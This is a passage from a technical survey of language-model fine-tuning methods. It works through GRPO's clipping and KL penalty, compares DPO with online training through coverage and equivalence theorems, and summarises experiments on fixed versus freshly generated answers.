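Clipping therefore removes the gradient only from tokens whose probability ratio has already moved past the limit in the rewarded direction. GRPO takes this rule from PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. They used the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms to make the objective pessimistic, so that it excludes large changes in the ratio that would improve the score but includes those that would worsen it.

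Clipping can also take effect during the first pass over a batch of answers. *DAPO* (2025), a modified version of GRPO from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, splits each batch into 16 mini-batches, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero, so clipping can take effect from the second mini-batch.

### The KL estimate

The exact KL divergence at one token position is a sum over the whole vocabulary. GRPO estimates it from the single token that the old policy wrote:

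k = π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1

If the reference model also gave the token in the example a probability of 0.30, then π_ref/π is 0.30/0.39 = 0.769, and k is 0.769 + 0.262 − 1, or about 0.032. With β at 0.04, the penalty reduces the token's contribution by 0.0013.

The plain log-ratio, log(π/π_ref), is a simpler estimate with the right average, but it is negative for any token that has become less likely. The formula for k adds π_ref/π − 1, which keeps every estimate from falling below zero. The added term averages to zero over tokens from the policy, so the average stays right. If the vocabulary has only one other token, whose probability has fallen from 0.70 to 0.61, that token's k is 0.010. Weighting the two estimates by the policy's probabilities gives 0.39 × 0.032 + 0.61 × 0.010 = 0.018, which is the exact KL divergence.

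That check used the current policy's probabilities as weights. On a second pass, the tokens come from the old policy, which generated the first token 30% of the time rather than 39%, and the average estimate drops to 0.016. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates this problem from another that remains even with fresh answers. An early token affects the text that follows, and therefore how far the policy departs from the reference model later in the answer. The gradient of k omits those later effects because it covers only the token's own position. GRPO's penalty therefore approximates the one in the KL-regularised objective from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO.

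With fresh answers, according to *DeepSeekMath*, the total weight on the gradient of a token's log-probability is

A + β × (π_ref/π − 1)

For the token that rose from 0.30 to 0.39, the penalty contributes a weight of 0.04 × (0.769 − 1) = −0.009. This is tiny beside an advantage of 1.73, but it persists after clipping has removed the reward gradient, because the penalty is outside the minimum. The penalty also resists the disappearance of tokens that were plausible under the reference model much more than it resists the rise of favoured ones. However far a token rises above its reference probability, the downward weight never exceeds β. If a token falls from 0.30 to 0.003, the upward weight is 0.04 × 99, or nearly 4, which is more than twice the advantage of a correct answer in the example.

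### Removing the reference model

Setting β to zero removes the reference model from GRPO and leaves the advantages, ratios and clipping unchanged. In DPO, β multiplies the whole margin, so setting it to zero would give every pair a loss of 0.693 and a gradient of zero, and training would stop.

*DAPO* drops the KL penalty on the grounds that a policy learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway. Its training raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from near 0% to 50%. This shows that the algorithm works without a reference model, but controlled experiments are needed to measure the effect of the penalty.

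*DeepSeekMath* keeps GRPO's advantages separate from the reference model by adding the penalty after computing them. InstructGPT-style PPO instead subtracts a log-ratio from the reward at each token. Yao and colleagues show that doing this in GRPO before computing the advantages would change the group's average and standard deviation, so an answer's advantage would depend partly on its distance from the reference model.

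GRPO's β is also on a different scale from DPO's. Multiplying all rewards by 10 makes the penalty in the KL-regularised objective ten times weaker relative to the reward, but it changes nothing in GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor. DPO also sums its log-ratio over the tokens of an answer, whereas the original GRPO averages k over them. Comparing a β of 0.04 in one method with 0.1 in the other therefore doesn't show which policy will stay closer to its reference model. Variants of GRPO that drop either normalisation change the meaning of β again.

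### Groups with equal rewards

A group whose answers are all correct or all wrong provides no training signal about the task, though generating it takes as much compute as generating any other group. The advantage formula divides zero by zero for such a group. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) describes the result as undefined, and programs treat the advantages as zero. Only the KL penalty, if the developer has kept it, still produces a gradient.

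Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out how often this happens. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, a group of G answers has equal rewards with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G

GRPO learns nothing from the rewards when every answer in a group receives the same one. If the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, this happens in 66% of groups of eight, but only 4% of groups of 64. Bay and Yearick applied the same calculation to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates, and found that 44% of groups of eight would provide no learning signal. The share in a real run changes as the policy improves, because the policy starts to always solve problems that it once solved only occasionally.

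*DAPO* discards groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong, and keeps generating until the batch is full of groups with both. Adding this step raised the AIME score from 42 to 50, the largest gain from any of the paper's changes. *DAPO* added it after four other changes, so its effect on plain GRPO could be different.

Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division by the standard deviation, still gets no learning signal from these groups, because their rewards don't differ from the average. Omitting the division does reduce the relative weight of nearly unanimous groups. Ignoring clipping, the KL penalty and length averaging, Bay and Yearick prove that, for rewards of 0 and 1, a first GRPO update equals the group's standard deviation times a contrast between the correct and the wrong answers. Without the division, the multiplier is the standard deviation squared. A group with one correct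 answer in eight then has 44% of the weight of an evenly split group, compared with 66% in standard GRPO. The division thus gives relatively more influence to problems that the policy almost always fails or solves.

### What clipping cannot do

Clipping does not restrain the first update on a batch, because every ratio starts at 1. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026) note in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* that a single large step can move the policy far from the old policy, and that clipping cannot then bring it back. If the ratio for a token in a correct answer jumps to 3, clipping removes that token's reward gradient, and the ratio stays at 3 unless something else changes it. Updates on other tokens can push it higher, because all tokens share the same parameters. The KL penalty does pull the policy back, but towards the reference model, which may be far from the old policy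 by then.

The ratio is also a poor measure of how much the policy has changed. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares two tokens. One rises in probability from 0.0001 to 0.01, which gives a ratio of 100, far outside the limits, although only about one percentage point of probability has moved. The other falls from 0.99 to 0.80, which gives a ratio of 0.81, within the limits, although 19 percentage points have moved. A better measure would be the total variation distance, the share of probability that has moved between tokens. It equals half the average of |ρ − 1| over tokens drawn from the old policy, whereas clipping uses |ρ − 1| for only the one token that was sampled.

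The upper clipping limit makes it hard for rare tokens to become common. With ε at 0.2, a token with probability 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012, while a token with probability 0.9 can't reach its limit of 1.08. *DAPO* therefore raises the upper limit on the ratio to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8. In the worked example, the correct answer's token has a ratio of 1.3, so clipping would still remove its reward gradient.

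### Reusing a batch

An answer's advantage goes out of date as the policy changes, even though the verifier's verdict on it stays valid. In the example, a correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 because a quarter of the group was correct. If training raises the success rate on that prompt to three-quarters, a correct answer in a typical new group has an advantage of 0.58. A stored answer would keep the old advantage and so have three times the weight of a new one in the update. Prompts can still be reused, since the policy can write a new group for the same prompt on every pass.

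PPO was designed to allow several updates on each batch of data. "Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" reports that doing this with an ordinary policy gradient is not well justified and often leads to destructively large changes to the policy. The paper compared ways of reusing batches on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that 0 was a random policy and 1 was the best result. Reuse with clipping scored 0.82, the best version with a KL penalty scored 0.74, and reuse with neither scored −0.39. The KL penalty measured distance from the old policy, not from a reference model. These were small networks controlling simulated bodies, so the scores are weak evidence of how much a batch can be reused when training a language model.

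The theoretical case for reusing data comes from trust region policy optimisation, PPO's predecessor. Its theorem guarantees that if the new policy stays close enough to the old one, improving the ratio-weighted advantages also improves true expected reward. The theorem assumes a separate advantage for each step. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) defines this advantage as the expected reward after a particular action minus the average expected reward from that point. PPO's value model estimates it for every token. Lanchantin and colleagues point out that the proof does not directly apply to GRPO, which has one advantage for the whole answer, and that *DeepSeekMath* offers no replacement. For this reason, they used only fresh answers in their own GRPO runs.

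The exact correction for an old answer multiplies its reward by the ratio for the whole answer, which is the product of its token ratios. Zheng and colleagues explain that this product varies too much to be practical, and that the token-by-token objective replaces it with a first-order approximation. For two tokens with ratios of 1.1, the product is 1.21 and the approximation is 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.20. For the earlier case of a 1,000-token answer whose tokens each become 1% likelier, the approximation is 11 instead of about 21,000. Clipping would not prevent this error, because each token's ratio is well within the limits.

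*Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the same gap for a single token. The current policy might be more or less likely than the old one to have written the text before that token, so a full correction also needs the ratios of all the preceding tokens. GRPO and PPO both discard those ratios, but in PPO's case trust-region theory limits the resulting error for advantages defined step by step. At the first update, all the ratios are 1, so discarding them has no effect. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states the general rule that the gradient of the token-by-token objective matches the true gradient at the policy that generated the data.

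Qi and colleagues supply a guarantee that does apply to one reward per answer. The classical one fails for language models because it contains the factor 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount on later rewards. Training on whole answers uses no discount, so γ is 1 and the factor is infinite. Their replacement, for answers of up to T tokens, is

true gain ≥ estimated gain − 2ξ × T(T − 1) × D²

where ξ is the largest possible reward in absolute terms and D is the largest total variation distance between the old and new policies at any token position. With rewards of 0 and 1 and answers of 1,000 tokens, keeping the error term below 0.01 requires D to be less than 0.00007. The token that rose from 0.30 to 0.39 has already moved at least 0.09. Qi and colleagues also prove a bound based on average movement, which is tighter for long answers. Both bounds describe the worst case, so exceeding them doesn't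 mean that training will fail, but at realistic lengths the guarantee covers only a policy that has barely changed. How many updates a batch can support in practice is a matter for experiments with stale answers.

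## What has been proved about offline and online learning

DPO and online training with a KL penalty start from the same objective, and early papers described them as equivalent in theory. Later proofs show that the equivalence holds only under strong conditions. Most of these proofs compare DPO with the two-stage method behind InstructGPT, in which developers fit a reward model to a fixed set of preference pairs and then use it to score new answers from the policy. Both methods learn from the same human judgements, but only the two-stage method samples from the policy. Other results concern whether GRPO's update is the same as DPO's, written in different notation.

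### A dataset that leaves out an answer

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the reference model gives each a probability of one third. The dataset contains only comparisons of A with B. Consider two policies:

| | A | B | C | KL divergence from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Second policy | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

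Both policies make A twice as likely as B, so the gap between the two log-ratios is log 2, or about 0.69, for each. The two policies therefore have the same DPO loss for any labels and any value of beta, even though the second policy nearly always gives an answer that nobody has judged.

An online method with a KL penalty distinguishes the two policies because it computes a log-ratio for C, which DPO never does. The second policy generates C 97% of the time, and each time the log-ratio is log(0.97 × 3) = 1.07. Its penalty is therefore nearly five times the first policy's.

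The fault here is in the data, because more than half of the pairs would have included C if the developer had sampled them from the reference model. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that exactly one policy minimises the expected DPO loss if both the sampling distribution and the reference model give every answer some probability. The expected loss is an average over all possible comparisons. But a finite dataset leaves out nearly all the answers a language model could write, so many policies can share the lowest loss on it.

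### Global and partial coverage

In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) proved a theorem about this weakness. They assume that the pairs come from the reference model, that the true rewards are bounded, and that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. They measure coverage by the largest value of π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) over all prompts and answers. Global coverage means that a single constant bounds this ratio for every possible policy. One possible policy always gives the reference model's least likely answer, so the constant must be at least 1 divided by that answer's reference probability. The constant is 3 in the example above. Partial coverage requires a bound only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference model.

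Song and colleagues then assume that DPO's implicit rewards are close to the true rewards on average over the reference model's answers. Without global coverage, even this doesn't guarantee a good policy. For example, suppose the reference model gives answers A and B a probability of 0.5 each and never produces C. The best policy never produces C either. If the implicit rewards of A and B are both too low by 0.01 and beta is 0.1, both log-ratios are too low by 0.1, so A and B together have only 90.5% of the probability. The other 9.5% has to go to C, whose log-ratio is infinite, and the objective falls to minus infinity. The error doesn't change the DPO loss, because it cancels when A is compared with B.

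With global coverage, DPO's shortfall from the best possible objective is at most proportional to

coverage constant × √(average squared reward error)

The two-stage online method has a guarantee of the same form, but with the constant for partial coverage, which is never larger and can be much smaller. The proof works because a bounded reward limits how far the optimal policy can go. Suppose the reward model's outputs lie between −R and R. Staying at the reference model scores at least −R and incurs no penalty. Any other policy scores at most R − β × KL, so the best one must satisfy

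KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ 2R/β

With R at 1 and beta at 0.1, the limit is 20. Online training can enforce it by sampling from the policy.

Song and colleagues assume that the reward model is bounded. They acknowledge that the online method would also fail on their counterexample if the reward model could give C an unlimited reward. They defend the assumption by pointing out that developers routinely clip or normalise rewards, whereas DPO's implicit reward has no natural bound.

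The difference between the methods is also smaller in practice than infinity against 20. A language model normally gives every sequence of tokens some probability, so global coverage holds with an astronomically large constant, but the constant for partial coverage can be enormous too. Song and colleagues calculate that a KL limit of 20 could allow the trained model to give an answer a probability of 0.5 when that is e^40 times its probability under the reference model. The theorem gives online training a better guarantee, but one that is useful only if the KL divergence stays small.

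### Adding fresh answers to DPO

Song and colleagues' remedy, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), keeps the DPO loss on stored pairs and adds a KL penalty. It estimates the penalty from the log-ratios of new answers that the policy generates at each step. These answers need no labels or reward model.

In the three-answer example, the added penalty is lower for the first policy than for the second. If the policy must keep A twice as likely as B, the penalty is lowest when A, B and C have probabilities of about 0.436, 0.218 and 0.346. With no evidence about C, HyPO keeps C's probability close to the reference model's one third.

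Song and colleagues tested HyPO on summarising Reddit posts, using two Pythia models and three random seeds:

| Model size | Method | Win rate, judged by GPT-4 | KL divergence from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The lower KL values confirm that the penalty works as intended. The gain in win rate is less certain for the smaller model, where the standard deviation across seeds was about 2.5 points for each method. HyPO's win rates were still below published PPO results, so controlling the KL divergence probably accounts for only part of the benefit of online training.

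Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment*, gave the same name to a different algorithm. Theirs collects preference labels on the new answers, mixes these pairs with stored ones and rewards exploration. It therefore needs a continuing supply of labels, but it gains information about answers like C, whereas Song and colleagues' version only discourages the policy from moving towards them.

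### Conditions under which the two routes coincide

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) builds on the observation that sampling from the policy creates no new human judgements. A reward model can only lose information about the preferences it learned from, so it is odd that fitting one and then training on its scores should work better than DPO.

They prove that under ideal conditions it doesn't. Suppose the reward model can represent exactly the same reward functions as the policy's implicit rewards, and that both methods find their exact optimum. DPO and the two-stage method then have the same set of solutions, however many pairs there are and whatever they cover. (The version with a reference model also requires that the best policy be one the network can represent.)

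This result and the coverage theorem rest on different assumptions, which is why they seem to conflict. A reward model trained only on comparisons of A with B can assign any value to C, just as DPO can. With beta at 0.1, if the reward model rates C about 0.46 above B, the second policy, which puts 97% on C, is the exact optimum of online training. Rewards between −1 and 1 easily allow an error of that size. Song and colleagues exclude it by assuming that the reward model is accurate on average over the reference model's answers, a third of which are C. Sampling shows that the policy has moved towards C, but it can't correct the reward model's error about C.

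A verifier provides new information each time it judges a new answer, so the argument about losing information doesn't apply to GRPO with a verifier. The equivalence theorem covers a reward model learned from stored verdicts, but not a verifier that keeps checking new answers.

### Judging and generating

Swamy and colleagues found that online training did better than offline training in their controlled comparisons, even with learned reward models. They considered several explanations and found most support for a generation-verification gap, meaning that judging an answer is easier than producing a good one.

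In a maze, for example, a model can learn what counts as a good route from a few preference pairs in which the preferred route reaches the exit without crossing a wall. Learning to walk the maze from comparisons requires evidence about the right direction at every junction. If networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, a reward model will learn more from the same preference pairs than a policy will. Reinforcement learning then computes a complicated policy from the simple reward.

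On this account, the two-stage method searches only policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches all policies. Swamy and colleagues prove that DPO would give the same result as the two-stage method if it were restricted to that smaller set, again assuming that the networks can represent the solutions. They know of no practical way to restrict it without first training a reward model.

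DPO's implicit reward doesn't provide the same shortcut, even though each reward function corresponds to a policy. Computing the implicit reward from a policy requires only logarithms, but converting a reward for whole answers into next-token probabilities requires planning, because choosing each token well depends on everything that might follow it. A model that learns the reward in DPO's form therefore has to learn the results of that planning as well.

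Swamy and colleagues tested the explanation on summarisation, again with Pythia models. Reward models with a single output score predicted held-out preferences better than DPO's implicit rewards did, although both started from the same checkpoint and learned from the same data. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked out its best answers about as well as larger ones did, which suggests that judging summaries is relatively simple.

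They then removed the gap in two ways. In the first test, the policy wrote two-word summaries, so generation needed almost no planning. An extra round of online training improved the win rate by about one percentage point at most. In the second, the reward was ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a summary written by a person. Scoring a summary this way requires knowing the human summary, and anyone who knows it can write it out. Online training did not improve the results, although another pass of offline DPO improved them slightly.

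Both results fit the explanation, but neither rules out others. There are far fewer two-word summaries than full-length ones, so a fixed dataset covers them better, and the coverage theorem would also predict a smaller online advantage. A reward model that can't predict ROUGE-L would guide training poorly under any theory. Swamy and colleagues also expect the online advantage to disappear with unlimited data, since enough comparisons would determine the policy directly. In their experiments the advantage stayed roughly constant as the dataset grew, which they attribute to the dataset still being far too small to determine the policy.

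### How fast greedy methods learn the best answer

The coverage theorem bounds the error of a whole policy. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, studies the narrower question of how many comparisons a reward model needs before it ranks the right answer first. "Greedy" here means that the method optimises its current reward estimate, with the usual KL penalty, and doesn't deliberately explore. The policy still samples its answers according to their probabilities.

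In the offline version, all the answers come from the reference model. In the online version, the current policy generates answers in each round, people compare them, and the learner refits the reward model to all the comparisons so far. Unlike in the earlier proofs, online learning here receives new human labels. Kang's results use regret, the value lost through imperfect learning:

| What the regret measures | Offline, after n comparisons | Online, total over T rounds |
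|---|---|---|
| The whole policy against the best KL-regularised policy (earlier results) | Proportional to 1/n | Proportional to log T |
| The reward model's top answer against the truly best answer (Kang) | Proportional to e^(−cn), for some constant c | Bounded, however large T is |

If 1,000 comparisons reduce the offline regret to 0.01, another 1,000 would halve it at the 1/n rate, but could reduce it to about 0.0001 at the exponential rate. A reward model can therefore identify the best answer long before the policy's probabilities are right. The online result also holds for a version of DPO trained on newly labelled pairs.

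The proof requires that the model can represent the true reward function. It also requires the best answer to every prompt to beat all the others by at least a fixed margin, under every reward function the learner considers. This second condition is demanding for language, where a good answer usually has paraphrases that are just as good. Kang replies that the margin should apply to meaningful differences between candidate answers.

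The constants could also be very large. With rewards between −1 and 1 and beta at 0.1, the policy may generate an answer up to e^20, or about 485 million, times less often than the reference model does, so online learning gets correspondingly few comparisons of it. Offline and online learning both have fast rates under these assumptions, so the result does not explain why online training should do better, and it does not cover GRPO.

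### In what sense GRPO is DPO

With rewards of 0 and 1, a GRPO update has a form that closely resembles DPO's. Take a group of K answers, of which m are correct and n are wrong. The average reward is m/K and the standard deviation is √(mn)/K, so the advantages are

correct answer: (1 − m/K) / (√(mn)/K) = √(n/m)

wrong answer: (0 − m/K) / (√(mn)/K) = −√(m/n)

Write s(y) for the score gradient of an answer, ∇ log π(y | x), which is the direction in which changing the parameters raises its log-probability fastest. Treating each answer as a unit and leaving out clipping and the KL penalty, the gradient is the average of advantage times score gradient:

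(1/K) × [ √(n/m) × (sum of s over correct answers) − √(m/n) × (sum of s over wrong answers) ]

The sum over correct answers is m times their average, and m × √(n/m) = √(mn). The sum over wrong answers is n times their average, and n × √(m/n) is also √(mn). Therefore

GRPO gradient = (√(mn)/K) × [ average s over correct answers − average s over wrong answers ]

For two correct answers in a group of eight, the multiplier is the group's standard deviation, √12/8 = 0.433, as in Bay and Yearick's result. The bracket equals the average of s(correct) − s(wrong) over all 12 correct–wrong pairs. A DPO step on one pair is also a positive multiple of s(preferred) − s(rejected). Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026) prove this correspondence in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*.

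They also conclude that DPO preserves GRPO's direction of optimisation, but this does not follow. Suppose two pairs from the same group push a parameter equally hard in opposite directions. GRPO gives both pairs the same weight, so their effects cancel. DPO gives less weight to a pair that the policy already ranks correctly relative to the reference model, so the parameter moves. With enough pairs pushing in different directions, the two methods can move a parameter in opposite directions.

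The objective keeps its pairwise form when it is clipped. Li, Lan and Qi (2026) show in *When Right Meets Wrong* that the clipped objective equals the group's standard deviation times the difference between two averages. The first is the average probability ratio of the correct answers, with each ratio capped at 1 + ε. Subtracted from it is the average for the wrong answers, with each ratio kept at or above 1 − ε. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) likewise derives a weighted contrastive loss, in which the answers come from the previous policy.

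Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, took this resemblance to its limit by running GRPO with only two answers per prompt. If one answer is correct and the other wrong, their advantages are +1 and −1. Otherwise both are zero. Two answers give a very poor estimate of the policy's success rate p, but the errors average out over many groups. A correct answer is paired with a wrong one with probability 1 − p, so the expected advantage of a correct answer is 1 − p. Similarly, the expected advantage of a wrong answer is −p. Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation, gives the same advantages when the group is large.

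In Wu and colleagues' experiment, GRPO with two answers per prompt retained 98.1% of the average performance of GRPO with 16 across five mathematics benchmarks. It generated 12.5% as many answers and took 21% of the training time. But the losses were uneven, and one 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 46.8% of the AIME 2025 problems at least once in 32 tries after training with two answers per prompt, compared with 56.4% after training with 16. The experiment shows that a contrast between two answers provides most of the useful training signal. It doesn't show that offline DPO would do as well, since the policy generated new answers throughout training.

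Gaikwad (2025), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, proves that GRPO and DPO are different objectives by means of a counterexample. Four answers, a, b, c and d, have rewards of 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2. GRPO's advantages for a and b depend on which other answers are in the group:

| Group | Average reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of a | Advantage of b | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
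| a and b | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 |
| a, b, c and d | 0.425 | 0.438 | 1.31 | 0.40 | 0.91 |

The rewards of a and b haven't changed, but the difference between their advantages has more than halved. The advantage of b has also changed sign, so GRPO lowers the probability of b in the group of two and raises it in the group of four. In DPO, the margin between a and b depends only on those two answers and the prompt. Gaikwad's method also separates KTO from DPO, because the weight KTO gives an answer depends on its position relative to the reference point.

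With rewards of 0 and 1, no advantage can change sign in this way, but advantages still depend on the group. The advantages of a correct and a wrong answer differ by K/√(mn), which is 2.0 in an evenly split group and 3.0 when one answer in eight is correct.

The positive and negative results are therefore compatible. For rewards of 0 and 1, GRPO and DPO build their updates from the same kind of difference between a better and a worse answer, but they weight those differences by different rules, and only DPO's rule requires a reference model. With graded rewards, GRPO has no fixed way of sorting answers into better and worse. The similarity is also irrelevant to coverage, because it concerns how the methods use a group of answers, not where the answers come from.

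### From idealised policies to trained networks

In the three-answer example, the probabilities had to add up to 1 but could otherwise change independently. A network uses the same parameters for every answer, so training on A and B also affects C. Song and colleagues use a simple model in which each answer has a list of numerical features and the policy's log-probabilities are linear in those features, up to a constant. If B's features lie halfway between those of A and C, making A twice as likely as B also makes B twice as likely as C. The probabilities must then be 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, so the comparisons of A with B are enough to rule out the second policy.

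They also ran a simulation with 100 answers and 16 features, in which the training pairs included only 50 of the answers. DPO and an online method both made the preferred answers less likely on average, but raised the probability of the best answer, which was not in the data. In another simulation, with 500 answers that shared no features, DPO shifted probability towards unseen answers regardless of their quality. A fall in the probability of preferred answers can therefore accompany either good or bad generalisation. Nobody can yet express the way real networks share information between answers as a coverage constant, so the theorems can't predict which will happen in a given run.

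The proofs also assume that training finds an exact optimum, which a finite run rarely does. Gaikwad notes that even equivalent objectives can produce different trained models, because their gradients differ in size.

The central guarantee does not hold for GRPO without a KL penalty, because the bound of 2R/β on the KL divergence grows without limit as β approaches zero. A verifier will still give new kinds of wrong answers a lower score, but it scores correct answers equally whether or not they resemble the reference model's. How far the policy drifts depends on the training run and can only be determined by measuring it.

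## Experiments comparing fixed with freshly generated answers

The theorems prove that freshly generated answers can help, but experiments are needed to measure by how much. A direct comparison of offline DPO with GRPO is hard to interpret because the methods differ both in where the answers come from and in how the loss uses them. The most informative experiments change only one of these.

### Five explanations tested in 2024

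Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, tested five explanations for why online training does better than offline training. They used T5 language models, most of which had 770 million parameters. Both the offline and online runs used IPO, a relative of DPO that trains towards a fixed gap between the two log-ratios (5 when beta is 0.1) instead of an ever larger one. The runs differed in where the answers came from.

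The researchers used a preference model with 11 billion parameters in place of human judges. They relabelled four public datasets with it and trained the offline policies on those labels. For online training, they fitted a smaller preference model to the same labels and used it to judge new pairs of answers from the policy. The large model then compared the trained policies' answers with those of a fixed, strong policy. Online training reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets and generally did better at the same KL divergence from the reference model, even though its labels came from the smaller model and the offline policies' labels came directly from the model used for evaluation.

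Tang and colleagues tested whether online training does better simply because it uses a wider range of answers. They saved every labelled pair from an online run and trained a new policy on the collection. Training on the pairs in their original order repeats the online run, apart from hardware rounding errors. When the same pairs were shuffled randomly, the policy did little better than ordinary offline training on most datasets, though it came close to the online result on Chat Arena, a set of chatbot comparisons. In a shuffled run, many early updates use answers that the policy wouldn't generate yet, and many late ones use answers that it no longer generates. The coverage theorems could not have predicted this result, because the exact optimum of a loss doesn't depend on the order of the data. Order matters only because training stops after a finite number of updates. Light shuffling did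 no harm, so the answers don't have to be perfectly fresh.

Training on better answers didn't close the gap between offline and online policies either. When the finished online policy generated both answers in every pair, the offline policies were only slightly better than the SFT model. Pairs worked best when at least one answer came from the SFT model, which was the offline policy's starting point. Offline training evidently depended more on the answers resembling the policy's own than on their quality.

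The offline policies were better than the online ones at telling good answers from bad. Judged by their implicit rewards, they ranked 60% to 70% of the stored pairs correctly, while the online policies ranked fewer than half correctly. The online policies still wrote better answers. Among the offline policies, ranking accuracy had little relation to win rate.

The last two explanations Tang and colleagues tested were the loss and the size of the model. The gap persisted on most datasets when they replaced IPO with plain SFT on the better answer in each pair. It also persisted in policies of up to 11 billion parameters, though it narrowed slowly with size. With the SFT loss, the shuffled online data worked as well as online training, which suggests that order matters mostly for losses that also make the worse answer less likely. All of these results come from small models writing short texts,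 with another model as the judge.

### Varying how often the answers are refreshed

Lanchantin and colleagues ran a similar comparison on a more recent model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and included GRPO. Offline DPO trained on answers from the starting model, while the semi-online and online runs refreshed the generating model every 1 to 100 updates. All runs used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶.

For mathematics, they took about 260,000 problems with known answers from a collection called NuminaMath, and a verifier checked the results. They tested the trained models on held-out NuminaMath problems, on 500 competition problems (MATH-500) and on a smaller competition set (AMC23):

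| Training | Updates between refreshes | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | Never refreshed | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Offline DPO achieved a little over half of online DPO's improvement on MATH-500. Refreshing the generating model just once every 100 updates recovered the rest. The NuminaMath results show the same pattern and are the most precise, with standard errors of about 0.5 points. On AMC23 the standard errors are about 5 points or more, too large to distinguish the methods. The standard errors are based on 50 sampled solutions to each problem, so they don't measure variation between training runs.

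For chat, the researchers used 1,000 real user prompts and a reward model, Athene-RM-8B. The benchmarks AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measured how often a judging model preferred the trained model's answers to a baseline's, with AlpacaEval correcting for answer length.

| Training | Updates between refreshes | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 judge | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
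| None | – | 27.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | Never refreshed | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 81.6 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | 78.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 83.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 75.2 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

(The published version of this table has two column headings swapped. The GPT-4o columns here match the paper's separate table on combined training.) The gap between offline and online DPO is far larger in chat than in mathematics. Frequent refreshing may also matter more, because the run with 10 updates between refreshes scored 7 points below online DPO on Arena-Hard, though the two nearly matched on AlpacaEval. An interval of 100 updates made chat training unstable.

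Online DPO belongs to two comparisons. It has the same loss as offline DPO but different answers, and it shares with GRPO the practice of generating new answers at every update but has a different loss. Subtracting the scores therefore separates the two effects:

| Change | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From fixed to fresh answers, with the DPO loss | +5.0 | +3.2 | +23.4 | +12.2 |
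| From the DPO loss to the GRPO loss, with fresh answers | −0.6 | −0.8 | −3.7 | +3.9 |

GRPO scored 4.4 points higher than offline DPO on MATH-500, and all of that lead came from using freshly generated answers. In two further trials, Lanchantin and colleagues changed the loss, and neither change made a substantial difference to the reward. They averaged the DPO loss over every pairing of a correct answer with a wrong one, instead of using a single random pair, and they added this averaged loss to the GRPO loss.

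The effect of fresh answers is harder to isolate in mathematics than in chat. In the mathematics runs, semi-online and online DPO also replaced the reference model whenever they refreshed the generating model, while offline DPO and GRPO kept the original one. Part of the 5.0-point difference could therefore come from the reference reset. None of the chat runs reset the reference model, so a reset cannot explain the chat gap. But at 32 prompts per update, a chat run of 1,500 updates goes through its 1,000 prompts 48 times. Offline DPO trained on the same answers on every pass, whereas online DPO trained on new ones and used many more scores from the reward model.

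The GRPO runs also left out two steps that the researchers found less stable: dividing by the group's standard deviation and averaging over answer length. Each group had eight answers. Groups of four lowered the MATH-500 score to 55.7, and groups of 12 gave no further benefit.

### Shrinking answers, falling entropy and longer chat replies

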